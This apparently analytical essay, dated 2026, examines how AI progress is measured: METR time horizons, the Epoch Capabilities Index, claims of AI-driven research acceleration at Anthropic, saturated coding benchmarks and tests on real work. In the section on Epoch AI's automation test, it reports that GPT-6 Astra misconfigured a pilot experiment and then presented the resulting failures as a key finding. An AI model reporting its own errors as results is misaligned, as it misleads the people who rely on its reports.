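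On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. She gave a 20% chance to a time horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

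The forecast depended most on the choice of trend. Another year of growth from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours gives about 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 at the rate since 2023 and more than 90 at the rate since 2024.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast looked far too low by 5 March. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

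The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. If the invented agent above had succeeded on nine of the four-hour tasks and seven of the 16-hour ones, its curve would have crossed 50% beyond the longest task, where there are no results to constrain it. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four of those reliably. Cotra's claim that the model could do many day-long tasks was therefore better supported than any exact horizon.

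She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it, but she doubted that the measure would still be meaningful at that length. METR wants tasks that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Debugging one failing test is a single piece of work, but several people can usually share a month-long project.

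If agents can do week-long tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they may be able to make progress on projects of almost any length, as the translation of Bun into Rust suggests. Cotra doubts that every project would divide so well, because splitting a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

### METR's longer tasks

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its next set of tasks appeared on 20 November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The post's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the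 new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This is faster than the January estimate for models since 2023 but slower than the one for models since 2024. Growth was therefore still very fast, but these figures show no sign that it had sped up again.

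A working week is about 40 hours, which was near the top of Cotra's January range. Judged by the reported figure, her first forecast was too low, but not by a huge amount, and her March guess of over 100 hours looks too high. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between, and stronger models came out in November.

Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, links this to training, since reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. All the tasks behind the original trend were scored automatically, which suits both METR's method and the way companies train models. The horizon could therefore keep doubling while models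 improve more slowly at work that needs judgement.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress with many benchmarks instead of one collection of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain why this is necessary in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. A saturated benchmark can't separate the best models, and a very hard one can't separate a weak model from an even weaker one when both score 0%. Models improve so quickly that each benchmark is useful for comparing them only briefly. But models released close together often get useful scores on the same benchmark, and a statistical fit can use these overlaps to place every model on one scale.

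The fit gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, with a curve like METR's between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 for both an older and a newer test. On the older test, model A scores 50% and model B 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the newer test, B scores 12% and model C 50%, which puts C two units above B and therefore four above A. Comparing A and C directly on either test would have shown much less, because C would score 98% on the older test, near the ceiling, and A would score only 2% on the newer one.

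Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In autumn 2026, Lee gave scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On mathematics alone, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but on software it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so the order of the leading models depends on the choice of benchmarks. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. However, Hong (2026) tested them on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither met the organisation's standard for an employee.

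A point on the index has no fixed meaning in terms of work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the same is true of every measure of AI ability. No existing scale has units that always represent the same improvement in ability, the way each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. The essay concludes that such measures can't show whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall.

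The objection is right about absolute claims. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steepening curve on an ordinary one, and neither chart is more correct. But a departure from the earlier trend on several measures at about the same time is still informative.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a break in four measures, using data from 2023 or later in most cases. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months of results. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

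On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies train for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of progress would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

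### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The speed-up that Epoch AI found began with reasoning models in 2024. A second one may have started in late 2025, possibly because AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces them.

Anthropic gave METR access to its staff and to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing use for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment's published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

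The estimate depends partly on internal models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz says that including recent internal models raised the figure from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate had not otherwise changed.

Outsiders can't check the claim about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

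Another way to judge the claim is to ask how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out without having seen the redacted parts:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
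2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With no extra compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for late 2026 is about ten times.

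Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models sped them up about 12-fold, close to Cotra's tenfold figure. But people are often poor judges of their own speed, and Cotra's figure depends on the assumption that AI caused the doubling, which is what it is meant to test. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper on time horizons, used the amount of code merged instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him. His figure is a minimum for an earlier date, so it is compatible with a tenfold speedup but is only weak evidence for it.

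### Could the faster growth be a one-off?

The main rival explanation is that companies rapidly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, which can happen only once. Suppose a company devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning. Each year, its total compute grows fourfold and its compute for reinforcement learning grows 20-fold. Reinforcement learning's share reaches 5% after one year and 25% after two. A third year of such growth would need 125% of the total, so from then on compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total compute. If its rapid growth caused the faster progress, progress should then slow.

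The timing supports this explanation for the first speed-up. Reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought all arrived within a few months of one another, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects. However, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, pointed out that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps by August 2025. He put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, which was a moderate gain from a very large increase in spending.

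Reinforcement learning is a less complete explanation for the speed of progress in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster. More compute for reinforcement learning can't directly cause that faster fall, although models trained that way may help to write or filter the text used in pretraining. Pachocki's view that AI research contributed little to the fall seems to conflict with METR's conclusion about Anthropic, but the companies may differ, and METR was explaining a broader measure of ability.

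*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump at Mythos Preview may also have been a one-off gain from an unusually large model, in which case progress could slow as Anthropic's compute returns to its usual trend. It raises the further possibility that Anthropic trains with its internal benchmarks more in mind, which would raise its scores on its own version of the index. An outside group could check this by running the same secret tests on successive models from several companies.

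Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts both explanations in part, attributing some of the faster progress to research becoming easier (his example is reinforcement learning) and some to AI adding to researchers' labour. He thinks the roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel any gain from extra labour. But the shortage could still appear later, because ten times as many ideas are of limited use to a laboratory that can test only twice as many.

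If the growth of reinforcement learning was the main cause, the rate of progress should fall towards its old level once that growth slows, even as AI does more of the research. If research done by AI was the main cause, the rate should hold or rise as the models improve, even when a company's compute grows no faster than before. Testing these predictions would require figures for ability, total compute and reinforcement learning compute from the same company over several years. Anthropic showed METR compute data of this kind, but the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the parts it redacted.

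## Do the milestones reflect ability at real work?

The clearest signs of faster progress come from programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Sceptics argue that such tasks make models look more capable than they are at ordinary work. Even if the sceptics are right, models could be improving just as fast at ordinary work as they are at these tasks.

### The sceptics' arguments

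In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the best-known arguments that the milestones are a poor guide to ability at real work. They argue that the easier a task is to grade, the less it resembles professional work, which depends on context. A model can pass a law exam, but most of a lawyer's work is unlike answering exam questions. They also expect even very capable models to change the economy slowly, as electricity did. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to reorganise them around electric motors.

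Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to treating a variety of tasks as evidence of general ability. A system that does well on held-out test data has generalised in a modest sense, but this is far from learning as flexibly as a person does. Bender says researchers still promoted task collections such as SuperGLUE as stand-ins for generality. This is a fair criticism of the models that topped SuperGLUE, which needed fine-tuning for each task, but it is weaker against a model that repairs software and analyses genomic data without retraining in between.

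Gebru and Bender (2026) make a similar argument about demonstrations in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*. They say independent experts found that the year's hacking incidents reflected poor security and that its mathematical breakthroughs were less new than they looked. The Navier–Stokes proof did build on other people's idea of using an outside force. But the problem had been open for decades and Lean has checked the proof, so marketing can't explain the result.

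In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) accepts that the models are impressive. But Naam uses numbers from inside AI companies to calculate that the tasks models do reliably at work are far shorter than benchmark-based charts imply.

Slow adoption by itself is weak evidence about ability, since regulation or the cost of reorganising may keep a firm from using a capable model. Testing models on the work itself provides better evidence.

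### Benchmarks that stopped working

According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Given both faults, Claude Opus 5's score of 97% looks odd, because a model can pass a faulty test only by matching details that aren't in the task description. It might do so by following the project's conventions or by remembering the original fix.

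Saturation also hid differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%, according to Kaliaperumal. Anyone choosing between them by the older benchmark would have thought them nearly equal, with Sol slightly ahead.

Passing the tests is also easier than getting code accepted into a project. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a METR study which found that project maintainers would not accept many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. A maintainer may turn down code that works but is clumsy, or that breaks something the tests don't cover.

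The coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It applies this stricter standard by grading each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. That is about half of what the leading models score on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks also differ, so stricter grading can't explain the whole gap.

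### ARC-AGI and puzzles nobody has practised

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be hard to prepare for. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule. The third, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win.

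In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, held by GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Witness, an independent set of held-out puzzles, it scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. If it had improved as much at unfamiliar puzzles in general, it should have stood out there too. Kaliaperumal says the results are consistent with training on similar puzzles. The gain only partly carried over, as sceptics would expect when developers train towards a test.

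That result was soon out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for the model of that name, which came out within about three months of Opus 5. Language models can therefore now solve games of this type. The score doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would do equally well on a new type of puzzle, and a Witness score would be a useful first check.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

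METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure the effect of AI on real programming. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial had 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

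The trial is strong evidence about the tools and people it studied. Newcomers to a project might have gained more from the same tools, because they have more to look up. The trial is also a reason to be cautious about self-reports, including the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves.

METR then began a larger trial with around 40 developers. By February 2026 it had concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it.

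A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and saves nothing on the rest, so it cuts the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the study includes only the other six. These take 5.5 hours with AI and 6 without, a saving of about 8%.

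Developers had also started running several agents at once, so a task can take as long as before, or longer, even though the developer gets more done in a day.

### Freelance projects

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

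The best agent scored 2.5% at first. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These agents also had better scaffolds than the earlier ones, so the increase is not due to the models alone. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

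These projects are not exam questions, and no program graded them. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is the best single piece of evidence that more than benchmark scores are improving. Even so, the leading model failed to complete nearly three in five projects acceptably. Each project also came with a finished brief, whereas a freelancer's client often changes the request halfway through.

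### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the same list of requirements they would use for a colleague. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to follow.

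Hong and colleagues say that 65% is a failing score, because a manager would reject or send back all of this work. They warn that the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the tasks, since the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. Judging work by whether a manager would accept it could also make progress look sudden, as exact-match scoring does for long answers. A model could climb from 65% to 95% without automating any task, and then automate several within months.

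Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that task and has dropped it from the test. Dropping it keeps the test useful, but the average now covers only work that models still fail at. When Hong retested in November with newer models, none of the six met the employee standard.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the tasks its researchers give to agents in their work. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated the share that agents finished without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

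The type of work mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the models had not improved. If they began delegating harder tasks, the success rate would understate the improvement.

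A tool that fails on more than half of such tasks can still be very useful when its failures are easy to spot. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), 101 people at OpenAI were surveyed about a hypothetical trade, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

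### Naam's comparison with the time-horizon charts

Naam compared these figures, and similar ones from Google, with what the benchmark trends imply. METR's tasks had become too short to measure the strongest models, so the benchmark side of the comparison uses 80% time horizons converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores.

The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. Naam's estimates are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the converted figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios were 33 and 41. Compared with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, they were 111 and 114. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

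Naam's choice of an 80% success rate strongly affects that last finding. One can draw a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month by placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
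| Length at which the curve crosses 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Length at which the curve crosses 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon on this curve doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moved, probably because agents fail at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as when a task needs a kind of code they write badly. Two points are weak support for a curve, and both crossings lie partly or wholly outside the range of the data, but the October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12.

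The odds of success (successes divided by failures) show a similar pattern. They grew at a rate of about sixfold a year on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and about ninefold on its longer ones. Kaliaperumal's fit for SWE-bench Verified gives 5.8-fold a year. On these measures, agents are much worse at OpenAI's real work than at the benchmark, but they have been improving at least as fast.

### Replies to Naam

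Critics have questioned whether the Capabilities Index is the right measure for this comparison. Converting one score into another adds error, and the result extends the trend past the longest tasks METR could test. But the gap is still large without the conversion. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks of about a working week at a 50% success rate, some 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table.

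Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models do. Matching the models removes much of this problem, and it cuts the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to 33. Anthropic's public models weren't far ahead, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Capabilities Index in October, though its internal models might be.

Naam could use little of Anthropic's data because the company had released less of it, and he criticised Anthropic for redacting the most informative evidence in METR's assessment. The one related figure Anthropic has published is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's because it relies partly on Claude's own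 ratings and doesn't include a success rate.

The third reply is that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. METR chooses tasks that have a solution, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system or to make an unworkable idea work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. Impossible tasks could therefore lower the 80% horizon considerably and the 50% horizon much less, which fits the pattern in the table.

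METR and OpenAI may also be basing their task times on different kinds of people. METR hires skilled people who are new to the code, while a company's researchers know their own code well. In METR's original study of time horizons, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. If OpenAI estimated times for someone who knows the system, a 12-minute task could be one to three and a half hours long on METR's scale, which would account for a good part of the factor of 33.

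Time horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra points out that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months, although the best measured horizon was then around 12 hours. The results were imperfect but better than the 12-hour horizon would lead one to expect. Both jobs, however, had much more precise specifications than most work does.

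### Work that needs judgement

METR's open-ended tasks of November 2026 were designed to measure work that no program can grade. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, and welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

Ability seems to be rising here as well, from a low level. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, whereas it rated the best models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile fully with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is set below usefulness. A change of one or two steps on a verbal scale also doesn't give a growth rate to compare with the doubling of time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends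 on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Even in mathematics, the reliability of a model's work depends heavily on whether a computer can check it. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, many with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The proof checker Lean would reject a proof with a sign error, but a human reader can easily miss one in an ordinary manuscript.

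The remaining mistakes may also be getting harder to see. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps. He says those gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI, for example, the program ran and the report was readable, but only someone who understood the experiment could notice that the main finding came from a badly chosen setting.
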